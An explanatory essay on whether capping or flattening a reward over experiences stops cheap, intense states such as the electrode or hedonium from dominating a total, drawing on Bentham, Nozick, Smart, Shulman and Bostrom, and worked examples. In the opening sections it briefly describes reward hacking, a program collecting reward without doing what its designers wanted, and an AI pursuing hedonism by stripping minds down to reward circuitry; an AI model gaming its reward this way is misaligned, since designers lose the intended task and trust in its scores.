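# Capping and Flattening Experiential Reward: Can It Stop Cheap Intense States from Dominating?

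## What is a reward over experiences, and why do cheap intense states win?

An experiential reward is a number that represents how good or bad an experience is to undergo, in a scheme that aims to maximize the total of these numbers. The scheme may be an ethical theory that ranks outcomes, a plan for spending resources, or the objective of a machine that learns from reward. In any of these, if some experience has a very high reward and takes very few resources to produce, the total is highest when all resources go to that experience and none to anything else people enjoy. A natural remedy is to cap the reward, or to flatten it so that each further unit counts for less. How much this helps depends on whether the cap applies to a moment of experience, a life, a population, a kind of experience, or the grand total.

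### From Bentham's sum to an agent's reward

Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) gives the classic method for adding up experiences. The value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it comes. To judge an act, Bentham starts with one person it affects, adds up the pleasures it will produce, including later ones that the first ones bring on, and subtracts the pains, counted in the same way. He then does the same for everyone else affected and adds the results. He did not expect people to do this before every decision, but he thought deliberation was more exact the closer it came to this procedure. The method sets no upper limit on intensity and simply adds each person's balance to the total, so one extremely intense experience can outweigh a great many mild ones.

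The recipe is based on hedonism, the view that pleasure makes a life go well and pain makes it go badly. On this view, welfare, or how well things go for a subject, is the balance of the two. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes sensory pleasure, which consists of pleasurable experiences, from propositional pleasure, which is being pleased that something is the case. Philosophers also disagree about whether an experience is a sensory pleasure because of how it feels or because of the subject's attitude toward it. An experiential reward could track either the feeling or the attitude, and either could at least conceivably take an extreme value.

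In machine learning, the single number reappears as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a higher score. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one received number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what a set of goals must be like for this claim to hold, without affirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that expressing a goal as reward can leave no room for incomparable outcomes or incommensurable values. For example, the view that friendship and bodily pleasure share no common scale does not fit this framework, whether or not the reward is capped.

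Heather Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner follows the logic of a hedonistic act utilitarian, someone who holds that the right act is the one that yields the most pleasure. Reward plays the role that pleasure plays for Bentham. She also connects the old objections to utilitarianism with reward hacking, in which a program collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. The parallel holds in that both maximize a sum, but it is weaker elsewhere. Bentham adds up everyone's pleasure, while a standard learning agent adds up only its own reward, and a program need not feel anything when it receives a score of 1.

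*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who fitted a utility function to language models' choices among experiences. They call the quantity "experienced utility" and located a zero point that separates bad experiences from good ones. Probes of the models' internal activations predicted the choices almost as well as the function fitted to the choices themselves (82.9% against 84.6%), so the quantity can be read from the activations. Ren and colleagues stay agnostic about whether it measures a feeling.

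### Electrodes, monsters and hedonium

The closest early case of a cheap intense state comes from a laboratory experiment in which the psychologists Olds and Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. They found regions where a rat would learn to press a lever to deliver the current itself. Rats would neglect food for the lever, and some pressed it every few seconds for hours. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) imagined people doing the same. A hedonist can usually object that crude pleasures lead to few others and often to a headache, but this objection doesn't apply to Smart's "electrode operator". He does a full day's work, comes home to a few hours at the switch and suffers no ill effects, and his pleasure is so great and so easy to repeat that it need not lead to anything else. Smart asked whether this is the state of society toward which people have been striving,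 and concluded that the pure hedonist would have to say yes.

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) varies the case so that the pleasures need not be crude. The machine can give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person floats in a tank and believes it is all happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not merely experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether the body in the tank is brave or kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than one people have built. If he is right about the refusal, something matters besides how a life feels from the inside, and no way of adding up a reward over experiences can capture it.

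Nozick's other famous case, the utility monster, illustrates a different objection. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes the original passage, in which the monster gains far more utility from each sacrifice than others lose, so a theory that maximises total utility seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. "Utility" here means welfare. In decision theory, it means a number whose probability-weighted average represents an agent's preferences among risky options. The objection is to letting the monster's joys crowd out everyone else's. Nothing in the case suggests that the monster is deluded or that its welfare is fake, and its joys may be as good as joys get. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the neutral term "super-beneficiary" for a being far more efficient than humans at turning resources into welfare.

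"Hedonium" extends the electrode example to the scale of the universe. Shulman (2012) coined the word in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* for computing matter that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, and used "dolorium" for the equivalent that produces pain. He argued that if a civilisation spread across the galaxy put even a modest share of its resources into either, human and animal life would be negligible in the hedonist's total. The EA Forum's entry *Hedonium* also describes a broader term, "utilitronium", which can mean matter arranged for whatever a utilitarian ultimately values, including satisfied preferences.

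Bostrom (2014), in a passage of his book *Superintelligence*, described how an AI with hedonism as its goal might go about the work. It would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not need, perhaps keeping the reward circuitry and dropping memory, perception and language. It might replace repeated computations with a lookup table, or let many minds share most of their machinery. An essay on the EA Forum, *Why I hope certain hedonic utilitarians don't control the...*, has a more homely version: simulate the moment at which someone's proposal of marriage is accepted, and run it on a loop, since this is probably much cheaper than simulating the courtship each time. The outcome is a monoculture, a world full of copies of whichever experience or life yields the most value per unit of resources. (Dislike of that sameness is what motivates the Saturation View, which limits how much each kind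 of experience can add.)

### Why a plain sum goes to one extreme

A fixed supply of resources and a constant resource requirement for each experience are enough to create the pull toward a single state, even without exotic technology. As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose 1,000 units of resources are available and there are three experiences to choose from.

| Experience | Reward | Cost | Reward per unit of cost | Copies that 1,000 units buy | Plain sum |
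|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good experience | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rich experience | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Cheap intense stimulus | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

No mixture of the three states gives a higher total reward than putting all the resources into the stimulus. Let r be the reward from one copy of a state, c the resources one copy uses, and s the resources given to that state. Those resources produce s/c copies, which add s × (r/c) to the total. Since the values of s sum to 1,000, the total is 1,000 times a weighted average of the three ratios in the fourth column. That average can't exceed the largest ratio, which belongs to the stimulus. Moving one unit of resources from rich experiences to the stimulus loses 1.5 units of reward and gains 1,000, no matter how many units have already been moved.

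Plain addition makes the plan all-or-nothing, whatever the size of the gap. Without the stimulus, the rich experience still drives out the ordinary one completely, at a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the stimulus is available but takes more than about 667 units of the budget to produce, the whole budget goes to the rich experience. The stimulus creates a separate problem when it wins, because many people find that outcome appalling.

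This argument depends partly on the resources needed for an experience staying constant as it is repeated or made more intense. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in people, boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure of a repeated stimulus, though they think designers could weaken these effects in digital minds. More intense experiences may also take more resources to produce. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an experience of reward r takes 1 + r²/100 units of resources. Reward per unit then peaks at 5, when r = 10, while an experience of reward 1,000 takes 10,001 units and gives only about 0.1 per unit. Maximising the plain sum would still mean making copies of one state, but a fairly mild one. In *The potatium shockwave*, Philip Trammell (2019) uses a similar rise in resource needs to argue that robots maximising total welfare would make mediocre experiences instead of getting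 as much as possible from every planet, though over a finite span of time they would tend toward higher levels. How bad the problem is therefore depends partly on what it takes to produce experiences, which nobody yet knows.

The stimulus in the table is 100 times as intense as the ordinary experience and costs a tenth as much, which together produce the thousandfold gap in the ratios. Either advantage alone would be enough for it to win. A stimulus with a reward of 1,000 and the ordinary cost of 10 would give a total of 100,000. One with the ordinary reward of 10 and a cost of 1 would give 10,000, still more than six times the rich experience's total. Shulman and Bostrom make the same distinction when they treat a digital mind's low cost of living separately from its possible capacity for pleasures beyond the human range.

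### Is it gaming?

People who dislike this outcome often say that the stimulus "games" the objective, which assumes that the reward is a proxy for something else. That is true of a machine whose designers used the reward as a proxy for a task, but in ethics it is disputed.

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette's *Precis of The Feeling of Value* defends what she calls analytic hedonism, the view that the goodness of pleasure is intrinsic to the experience and that we observe it directly by having the experience. On this view, if a stimulus really feels as good as a reward of 1,000 implies, then a world full of it is as good as the sum of the rewards indicates, and a cap would throw away real value.

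The hedonist can also explain why most of us recoil. Smart observed that calling someone happy partly expresses a favourable attitude to that person's state. We now want to write a book or get into a cricket team, so we dislike the prospect of the electrode, even though we might be perfectly contented once the current was on. On this account, the recoil reflects our present wants and leaves open how good the life would be. Shulman adds, in the discussion under his essay, that our intuitions are probably skewed because we have so little experience of pleasures that strong. This is a fair reason to distrust the recoil, but it doesn't support the figure of 1,000.

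Nozick replies that we can see the gap between feeling and value without imagining a machine. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life in which, unknown to the child, friends sneered and the spouse was unfaithful. He wrote in 1989 that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". On this account, pleasure is worth having largely as a response to something, and the electrode produces pleasure without anything to respond to. He also asked readers who say they would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, before they used their theory to overrule it. That is a good question to put to a hedonist, but it will not persuade one who thinks a theory should correct first impulses. Smart ended by calling the disagreement an ultimate difference in attitude, and it is hard to see what further fact would settle it.

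Part of the disagreement is factual, however. The rats' lever-pressing showed that the current motivated them, but that it felt wonderful is only inferred from their behaviour. If someone measures reward by behaviour, or by a signal in a machine, and the feeling is absent, hedonists will agree with everyone else that something has gone wrong. They defend the stimulus only when the 1,000 reflects how good the experience actually feels.

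A cap is most useful to people whose position lies between the two camps. They may accept that only experience matters, and that the stimulus feels as good as claimed, but still object to simply adding up the rewards. Nozick points out that most of us would prefer a life that gets better over time to one that gets worse, even if total happiness were equal, so even a person who cared only about happiness would care how it was spread out. The utility monster raises the same worry about how happiness is spread across people. Changing how the rewards combine addresses these objections directly. It does much less for those who share Nozick's objection to the machine, because it lowers the score for an hour at the electrode without changing what happens in that hour.

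### Caps and curves

The usual ways of changing how rewards combine start by replacing each reward x with f(x), for some rule f. A hard cap, which machine-learning researchers call clipping, counts everything above a limit C as exactly C:

f(x) = min(x, C).

A concave transform is a rising curve that flattens, so that each further unit of reward counts for less. It need not have an upper limit, and the square root has none:

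f(x) = √x.

A saturating transform is a concave transform that does have an upper limit, which it approaches and never reaches:

f(x) = x/(x + k).

Here the limit is 1, and the curve reaches half of it when the reward equals k. Multiplying the formula by a positive constant makes that constant the new limit. All three formulas apply only to rewards of zero or more, so pain needs a separate rule.

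The stimulus has 100 times the raw reward of the ordinary experience, and each rule reduces that ratio by a different amount. A hard cap at 30 reduces it to 3 and gives the stimulus the same reward as the rich experience. The square root reduces it to 10. The saturating formula with k = 10 gives the ordinary experience 0.5, the rich one 0.75 and the stimulus 0.99, which reduces the ratio to about 2.

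The result also depends on whether the curve is applied before or after adding. A curve inside the sum transforms each experience before adding, so under the square root two ordinary experiences of 10 each are worth √10 + √10, or about 6.3. A curve outside the sum transforms only the total, so the same two experiences are worth √20, or about 4.5.

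## What does a cap or a flattening curve change when it is applied to each experience?

Ethicists already work with a theory that has a curve inside the sum. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* writes out their formula next to the utilitarian one. For N people with welfare levels w₁ to w_N, utilitarians score an outcome as w₁ + … + w_N, and prioritarians score it as

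g(w₁) + … + g(w_N),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. With experiences in place of people, this is the flattening remedy. A hard cap fits the same formula more loosely, since min(x, C) stops rising at C.

Applying a cap or curve to each experience changes the score of each copy but not the number of copies a budget buys. Value per unit of cost becomes f(r)/c, and the whole budget still goes to whichever state has the highest ratio. The table shows this ratio for the ordinary experience (reward 10, cost 10), the rich one (reward 30, cost 20) and the stimulus (reward 1,000, cost 1). It also includes the natural logarithm, ln(1 + r), a curve that rises ever more slowly but has no upper limit.

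| Rule for each experience | Ordinary | Rich | Stimulus | Stimulus's lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 667 times |
| Hard cap at 30 | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 20 times |
| Square root | 0.32 | 0.27 | 31.6 | 100 times |
| ln(1 + r) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 6.91 | 29 times |
| r/(r + 10) | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.99 | 20 times |

The rules produce scores in different units, so scores are comparable only within a row. The cap, the logarithm and the saturating curve all cut the stimulus's lead from several hundredfold to between 20-fold and 30-fold, but the stimulus still receives all 1,000 units of the budget in every row.

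Under each of the three smooth curves, the ordinary experience overtakes the rich one for second place, because the rich one costs twice as much but no longer gets twice the score. If the stimulus were not an option, applying any of these curves would switch a planner from funding only rich experiences to funding only ordinary ones.

A curve changes only how intensity is scored, so the stimulus still takes a tenth of the resources that the ordinary experience takes. Even a cap at 10, which gives all three states the same score, leaves their ratios of score to resources at 1, 0.5 and 10, with the stimulus highest.

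### Why a cheaper and more intense state cannot lose

The same thing happens with any other numbers. Let state A have reward a and cost c, and let state B have reward b and cost d. A is at least as intense as B and no dearer, so a ≥ b and c ≤ d. Let f be any rule that never gives a negative score and never falls as the reward rises. Then

f(a)/c ≥ f(b)/c ≥ f(b)/d.

The left-hand inequality holds because f never decreases, so f(a) is at least f(b). The right-hand one holds because dividing a non-negative number by a larger amount of resources can't increase it. A therefore does at least as well as B per unit of resources, and does strictly better if B's score is above zero and A uses fewer resources. At most, a curve can produce a tie, for instance between two states that use equal resources and both lie above a cap.

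The proof does not depend on the shape of the curve, so it covers logarithms, hard caps and step functions. The flattest rule it allows gives every good experience a score of 1, however intense. A planner who follows that rule puts all available resources into whichever good experience takes the fewest resources to produce.

Both conditions on f matter. A rule that peaked at 30 and then declined could make the stimulus lose, but it would also imply that making a wonderful experience more wonderful, with nothing else changed, would make the world worse. It is hard to think of a reason to accept that other than wanting the stimulus to lose. With negative scores the inequality can reverse, and it should. If two pains are equally bad, the one that takes fewer resources to produce does more damage, because the same resources produce more of it.

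Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) claims that, given fixed resources and the ability to copy minds, any view of populations that depends only on welfare levels will recommend making essentially one sort of life, whichever yields the most value per unit of resources. A curve applied to each experience also depends only on levels. It can change which experience fills the world, but one experience still fills it unless there is a tie. Forethought's own formula first applies a function to each item's welfare. This function is a straight line by default, but it can be curved to give priority to low welfare. A separate curve, applied to the combined welfare of similar items, is what makes near-duplicates add less and less.

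### Where a cap does change the winner

A cap can stop an intense state from dominating if that state also uses a lot of the budget. Suppose the stimulus still gives a reward of 1,000 but uses 25 units of the budget. Under the plain sum, it gives 40 per unit, compared with 1.5 for the rich experience. Under a cap at 30, it gives 30/25, or 1.2 per unit, so the rich experience wins. The full budget of 1,000 units allows 40 copies of the intense state, for a capped total of 1,200, or 50 rich experiences, for a total of 1,500.

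In general A beats B when

f(a)/f(b) > c/d,

that is, when the ratio of their scores exceeds the ratio of their costs. Flattening shrinks the left side and leaves the right side alone. For a state with a reward of 1,000, the square root lowers the cost at which it stops winning from about 667 units to 100, the logarithm lowers it to about 29, and the cap at 30 and the saturating curve both lower it to about 20. So at a cost of 25 the cap and the saturating curve unseat it, and the logarithm doesn't: it gives the intense state 0.28 per unit against 0.24 for the ordinary one.

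Whether the curve has an upper limit matters more as the available rewards grow. Under the logarithm, a state that takes 25 units to produce beats the ordinary experience once its reward passes about 400. A state that takes 100 units needs a reward of about 26 billion, which is absurd but finite. Under the cap at 30, nothing that takes more than 20 units can beat the rich experience, whatever its reward. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter draws a similar contrast for populations, granting that an upper bound blocks the trade of a utopia for n barely happy lives, whereas a logarithm only raises the number of lives required to something like 10ⁿ. However, the commenter doubts that anything justifies the bound.

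A cap can also have no effect. If an experience of reward r takes 1 + r²/100 units of resources, as in the earlier illustration, the plain sum already favours a reward of 10, so a cap at 30 changes nothing. The logarithm flattens the curve at every level of reward and lowers the best reward to about 5.4. A hard cap on each experience is therefore useful only when intense states take few enough resources to be favoured by the plain sum, but too many to be favoured once their scores are capped. People worry about the electrode and hedonium because these might take so few resources that they would be favoured even with capped scores.

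### From intensity to number

A concave curve has a side effect that is easiest to see when reward is exactly proportional to the resources used. A fixed amount of resources then produces a fixed amount of raw reward, say 1,000, and the only choice is how to divide it among experiences. Under the plain sum, the total is the same however it is divided.

Under a concave curve g with g(0) = 0, smaller portions never score lower. Concavity means that the curve never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Take the line from zero to r. At r/n, the height of the line is g(r)/n, so

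g(r/n) ≥ g(r)/n, and therefore n × g(r/n) ≥ g(r).

Replacing one experience of reward r with n experiences of reward r/n never lowers the total, and always raises it if the curve is strictly concave.

| How 1,000 units of reward are divided | Hard cap at 30 | ln(1 + r) | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 experience of 1,000 | 30 | 6.9 | 32 |
| 100 experiences of 10 | 1,000 | 240 | 316 |
| 1,000 experiences of 1 | 1,000 | 693 | 1,000 |
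| 10,000 experiences of 0.1 | 1,000 | 953 | 3,162 |

As the portions shrink, the total score approaches 1,000 under the logarithm but grows without limit under the square root, where a million experiences of 0.001 score about 31,600. A planner who adopted the square root to stop intense experiences from dominating would therefore end up favoring a vast number of barely pleasant ones. The hard cap avoids this problem because it is linear below the limit, so dividing further gains nothing once every portion is under 30.

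A fixed overhead for each experience would stop the slide towards ever weaker experiences. If each experience takes one unit of resources to host, plus one for each unit of reward, the logarithm gives the most value per unit of resources at a reward of about 1.7. Under the same assumptions, the plain sum favours the most intense experience available, so flattening moves the optimum from the top of the scale to somewhere near the bottom.

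Capping or flattening the reward of each experience can make it easier for many mild experiences to outweigh fewer intense ones, which should be unwelcome to anyone who dislikes trading quality for quantity. In his *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines an angel who offers a soul the life of the composer Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven, or the life of an oyster, which consists only of mild sensual pleasure and can last as long as the soul likes. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", quotes the case and takes the oyster's side. Suppose each year of Haydn's life has a reward of 100 and each of the oyster's years a reward of 1. Under the plain sum, the oyster overtakes Haydn after 7,700 years. Applied to each year before adding, a cap at 30 reduces that to 2,310 years, the square root to 770, and the logarithm, taken as log(1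 + reward), to about 513.

Kraut explains in his review, *Rethinking the Good*, that trades of this sort are the main theme of Larry Temkin's book on moral ideals. Temkin (2014), in a short summary of the book also titled *Rethinking the Good*, uses a "spectrum argument" to challenge transitivity, the axiom that an outcome which beats a second one also beats everything the second one beats. The table above can serve as a spectrum. Someone might accept each small step, from a few strong experiences to somewhat more that are slightly weaker, and still judge the last row worse than where they began. No curve can represent that combination of judgments, because a curve gives every outcome a number, and the ordering of numbers is transitive. Anyone who adopts a strictly concave curve accepts the last row along with the steps.

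A comment under the forum post *The Very Repugnant Conclusion* expresses a hope that many people have for flattening, that with logarithms "in the right places" and limited resources, the best population is not repugnant. The example has both logarithms and limited resources, yet it produces a large number of faint pleasures if reward is proportional to the resources used, or a world filled with the stimulus if the stimulus takes few resources. The proposal therefore depends on where the logarithms are applied, and the single experience doesn't look like one of the right places.

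### Moments, and what counts as one

Applying a curve to each moment can also override what is good for the person living through those moments. Andrić and Herlitz (2022), in *Prioritarianism, timeslices, and prudential value*, object to timeslice prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off a person is when they receive it. They show that, on this view, delaying gratification can make the outcome worse even though the delay is better for that person and worse for nobody else.

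Suppose, with made-up figures, that a person can enjoy a treat now, giving two moments worth 20 and 30, or wait for a bigger one, giving moments worth 10 and 42. Waiting has the higher total, 52 against 50. Under ln(1 + r), however, enjoying the treat now scores 6.5 and waiting scores 6.2, so the curve ranks the treat now above waiting. Andrić and Herlitz take this as a violation of Weak Pareto, roughly the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Cato and Hirose (2024), in *Timeslice Prioritarianism, Prudence, and Weak Pareto*, reply to the objection and describe prudence and Weak Pareto as only "purportedly" uncontroversial. A prioritarian about moments can deny that the person's own total settles which option is better. But that denial is hard to accept for a planner who adopted the curve only to stop one stimulus from dominating and had no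 objection to patience.

There is also the awkward question of what counts as one experience. An hour with a total reward of 1,000 comes to 30 under a cap of 30 per experience. Divide the hour into sixty minutes of about 16.7 each and the same cap doesn't touch it. The obvious repair is to apply the rule to intensity at each instant and then add up over time:

total = ∫ f(i(t)) dt,

where i(t) is the intensity at time t. Cutting the hour into pieces then makes no difference to its value, though a longer stretch at the limit still adds more, just as extra copies do.

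Experiences that happen together raise the same difficulty. Forethought gives the example of having a creative insight during a headache, which could be treated as one composite experience or two atomic ones. Suppose the insight is worth 40, the headache is worth −10, and the cap is 30. The composite is worth 30, so the cap leaves it unchanged. If the two are counted separately, the cap reduces the insight to 30, and subtracting 10 for the headache leaves a total of 20. A plain sum gives the same total however experience is divided, so nobody needs to decide how to divide it.

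### A curve outside the sum

Adding the raw rewards and bending only the total has a much weaker effect. If φ is a strictly increasing curve, then φ(X) > φ(Y) exactly when X > Y. The three ways of spending the whole budget give totals of 1,000,000 for the stimulus, 1,500 for rich experiences and 1,000 for ordinary ones. The formula ln(1 + total) converts these to 13.8, 7.3 and 6.9, in the same order. This is true of any costs and any menu, so a strictly increasing curve on the total can't unseat even the 25-unit state that loses under a cap on each experience. (A hard cap on the total is not strictly increasing. It makes everything above the limit tie, and the worry then becomes how much effort goes into reaching the limit with certainty.)

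A curve on the total can change how a planner chooses under risk. Suppose the planner can either fund rich experiences for a sure total of 1,500 or gamble on an untested stimulus that yields 1,000,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise. A planner who maximises the expected plain total gambles if p exceeds 0.15%. One who maximises the expected value of ln(1 + total) gambles only if p exceeds about 53%. This added caution might matter a good deal while people are still unsure whether the stimulus feels like anything, but both planners choose the stimulus once it is certain to work.

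The order of operations matters here too. *Assessing risky social situations* points out that, for a utilitarian, the sum of people's expected utilities equals the expected value of the sum. A curve breaks that identity. If the planner calculates the expected total first and then applies a strictly increasing curve to it, gambles rank the same as they would with no curve. The curve can change the ranking only if the planner applies it to each possible total before averaging.

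*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) mentions a more drastic way of separating risk from value, a rule that ranks sure outcomes by total welfare and then picks the gamble whose worst possible outcome is best. In the example, it would choose the rich experiences at any p below 1 and the stimulus at p = 1. The paper defends a dominance principle which this rule violates, along with several others, so anyone who accepts the principle cannot also accept the rule.

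A curve on the total also makes a choice depend on unrelated experiences elsewhere. Suppose the world already contains 1,000,000 units of reward that neither option affects. Under ln(1 + total), the gamble on the stimulus is now the better option once p passes about 0.22%, compared with 53% in an empty world. A successful gamble only doubles the total, and a failed one still leaves the existing million units. The logarithm is much closer to a straight line between one million and two million than between zero and one million, so it penalizes risk much less. A curve inside the sum avoids this dependence because it scores each experience separately, but it still penalizes risk over how rewarding an experience will be. An even chance of an experience worth 30 or of none has an expected reward of 15, but its expected score under ln(1 + r) is only 1.7, below the 2.4 for a certain reward of 10.

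### What a cap discards

Under a hard cap at 30, experiences of 31 and 1,000 get the same score. A planner would therefore have no reason to turn one into the other, and would have a reason not to if doing so used any resources. Learning agents trained on clipped rewards lose the same distinctions. The saturating curve r/(r + 10) keeps the order but leaves only a small gap, with scores of 0.76 and 0.99.

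*Ethics Needs A Marginal Revolution* argues against a cap on how much well-being a life can contain by considering the value of the next bit of benefit. One of its targets is Temkin's capped model of ideals, on which pleasure and each of the other things that make a life go well can benefit a person only up to a limit. The post grants that this is intuitive as a claim about the total value of a life, but finds it extremely implausible as a claim about the next bit of benefit. The same objection applies to single experiences. If no moment can count for more than 30, then making a moment already at that limit ten times better does no good. This is harder to accept than the limit itself, though the two claims are equivalent for such a moment.

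A defender of the cap could partly answer this by having the planner compare raw totals whenever capped totals tie. The planner would then accept improvements that require no sacrifice elsewhere, but would still reject those that do, however large they are. The defender might also say that the cap limits how much a moment may take from everyone else, rather than measuring how good the moment is. This is more promising, but it concerns competition between people, and a cap on moments applies just as strictly to someone alone on an island.

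*Health(care) and the temporal subject* argues for momentary sufficientarianism in healthcare, the view that what matters is that people have enough at a given time. A hard cap on each moment comes close to this view. The paper observes that pain relief seems at first to fit a momentary principle naturally, whereas extending life seems to call for a different perspective. But pain relief improves bad moments, and someone could give those priority without holding that good moments stop counting above some level.

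A clip does more serious harm when it is applied to pain. If no experience can count for less than −30, an agony of −1,000 scores −30, and four minor pains of −10 each come out worse than the agony. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* presents a case called "Torture for Micro Pleasures" as a counterexample to classical utilitarianism. A micro pleasure is just intense enough to cancel a micro pain on the classical utilitarian's count. If each micro pleasure has a reward of 1, it takes 1,001 of them to outweigh the agony under the plain sum. With the clip, it takes only 31, even if the agony is a thousand times worse. Anyone who thinks plain addition lets tiny pleasures outweigh torture too easily should think this rule much worse.

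Leaving pain unclipped avoids that result but makes the rule lopsided. If joy is clipped at 30, a joy of 1,000 that comes with a pain of −50 scores 30 − 50, or −20. The rule then implies that the person would have been better off with neither, even if they would gladly go through both again. A curve that gives extra weight to severe pain makes the rule more lopsided.

Forethought regards the treatment of suffering as the strongest argument against its own view. Its curve limits how much suffering can count within a region of similar experiences, so once there is enough of it, additional victims who suffer in similar ways add almost nothing. Forethought calls this "cheap suffering". By contrast, a clip on each experience doesn't discount additional victims, but it ignores how far each one's suffering exceeds the limit.

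## On what scale is experience measured, and is it already bounded?

The rewards of 10, 30 and 1,000 in the earlier examples are invented, and the meaning of a reward of 10 is still undefined. This matters fairly little for the plain sum, because if a planner switches to a unit ten times as large, every total is divided by ten and the order of the options stays the same.

With most curves, changing the unit of reward can change which experience ranks higher. Per unit of resources, ln(1 + r) puts the ordinary experience (reward 10, cost 10) ahead of the rich one (reward 30, cost 20), by 0.24 to 0.17. If the unit of reward is ten times as large, the rewards become 1 and 3, and the two experiences tie at 0.069. If it is a hundred times as large, the rewards become 0.1 and 0.3, and the rich experience wins by 0.013 to 0.0095, though the experiences themselves are the same. The effects of a cap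 at 30 and of the constant k in r/(r + k) also depend on the unit. To give a cap meaning, its author has to identify an actual experience and say that no moment may count for more than that one.

Comparisons using the square root don't depend on the unit, since changing the unit multiplies every score by the same number. But they do depend on where zero is set. With the original zero, the ordinary experience leads by 0.32 to 0.27. If the zero moves up by 9, the rewards become 1 and 21, and the rich experience leads by 0.23 to 0.10. The plain sum also needs a zero whenever a planner can choose how many experiences to create. If the numbers record only which of two experiences is better, flattening them is meaningless, because √r then carries exactly the same information as r.

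### Trading intensity against time

One way to give the numbers meaning is to ask how much time at one intensity is worth a given time at another. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) formalized this idea in *Back to Bentham?*. They separate "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from "experienced utility", how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He never remembers the shock, so each morning the toasters have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utilities differ.

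The theory starts from the intensity of pleasure or displeasure at each instant, u(t). It requires only that an observer can rank any two instants and can recognise a neutral state, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Three axioms then govern the value of a whole episode. Adding a neutral stretch makes no difference to it. Raising the intensity at any instant never lowers it. And replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. Given some technical conditions, Kahneman and colleagues prove that these axioms hold exactly when episodes rank by

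∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v never decreases and v(0) = 0. Everything about v is then settled except the choice of unit. If a minute at intensity A is as good as two minutes at intensity B, then v(A) must be twice v(B). Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, gives an example with pain. If one minute rated −5 is as bad as two minutes rated −3, the first rating must count for double the second, whatever the raw numbers suggest. On such a scale, a stimulus with an intensity of 1,000 is one whose every minute is worth 100 minutes of an ordinary pleasure of intensity 10.

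In *Measuring the hedonimeter*, Skyrms and Narens (2019) compare the method to how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived decision-theoretic utility from preferences among lotteries. Duration takes the place of chance, so an hour spent two-thirds at intensity A and one-third at B corresponds to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. If all episodes are equally long, the resulting scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale. If episodes can differ in length, an episode of no length must have a value of zero, and the neutral intensity is the one that can continue for any length of time without changing an episode's value.

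Each person's scale still has its own arbitrary unit, so the trades Peter makes among his own hours can't show how his unit compares with Paul's. Skyrms and Narens conclude that Nozick's utility monster is meaningless on this scale, because the story assumes a common unit for the monster and its victims. Weighing an intense stimulus against rich experiences still makes sense within a single life, but a planner who weighs a stimulus for one mind against rich experiences for another has to assume how their units compare. Kahneman and colleagues offer some support for that assumption among people. An observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute, and the average of each patient's worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Extending the assumption to a mind of a very different design would require separate evidence.

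Skyrms and Narens suggest multiplying people's totals instead of adding them. Suppose Peter gets 5 from option A and 4 from option B, while Paul gets 2 and 3. The products are 10 for A and 12 for B, so B wins. If all of Peter's numbers are multiplied by 100, the products become 1,000 and 1,200 and B still wins, whereas the sums go from a tie to a clear lead for A. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the rule is equivalent to applying a concave curve to each person's total before adding. Skyrms and Narens adopt it for reasons of measurement, not to restrain intense states. The rule can't settle how many happy minds to create, because adding a life worth 2 doubles the product, adding one worth 0.5 halves it, and the choice of unit determines whether a given life is worth more or less than 1. With pains, the rule also favours inequality, since it ranks pains of 1 and 20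 (product 20) as better than pains of 5 and 5 (product 25).

Memory is a poor guide for whoever has to make the trades. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, though it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more. Among colonoscopy patients, the length of the procedure correlated only 0.03 with their overall rating of it afterwards. People who see two such pain profiles side by side almost always choose the one with less pain, so direct comparison looks like the better way to collect trades.

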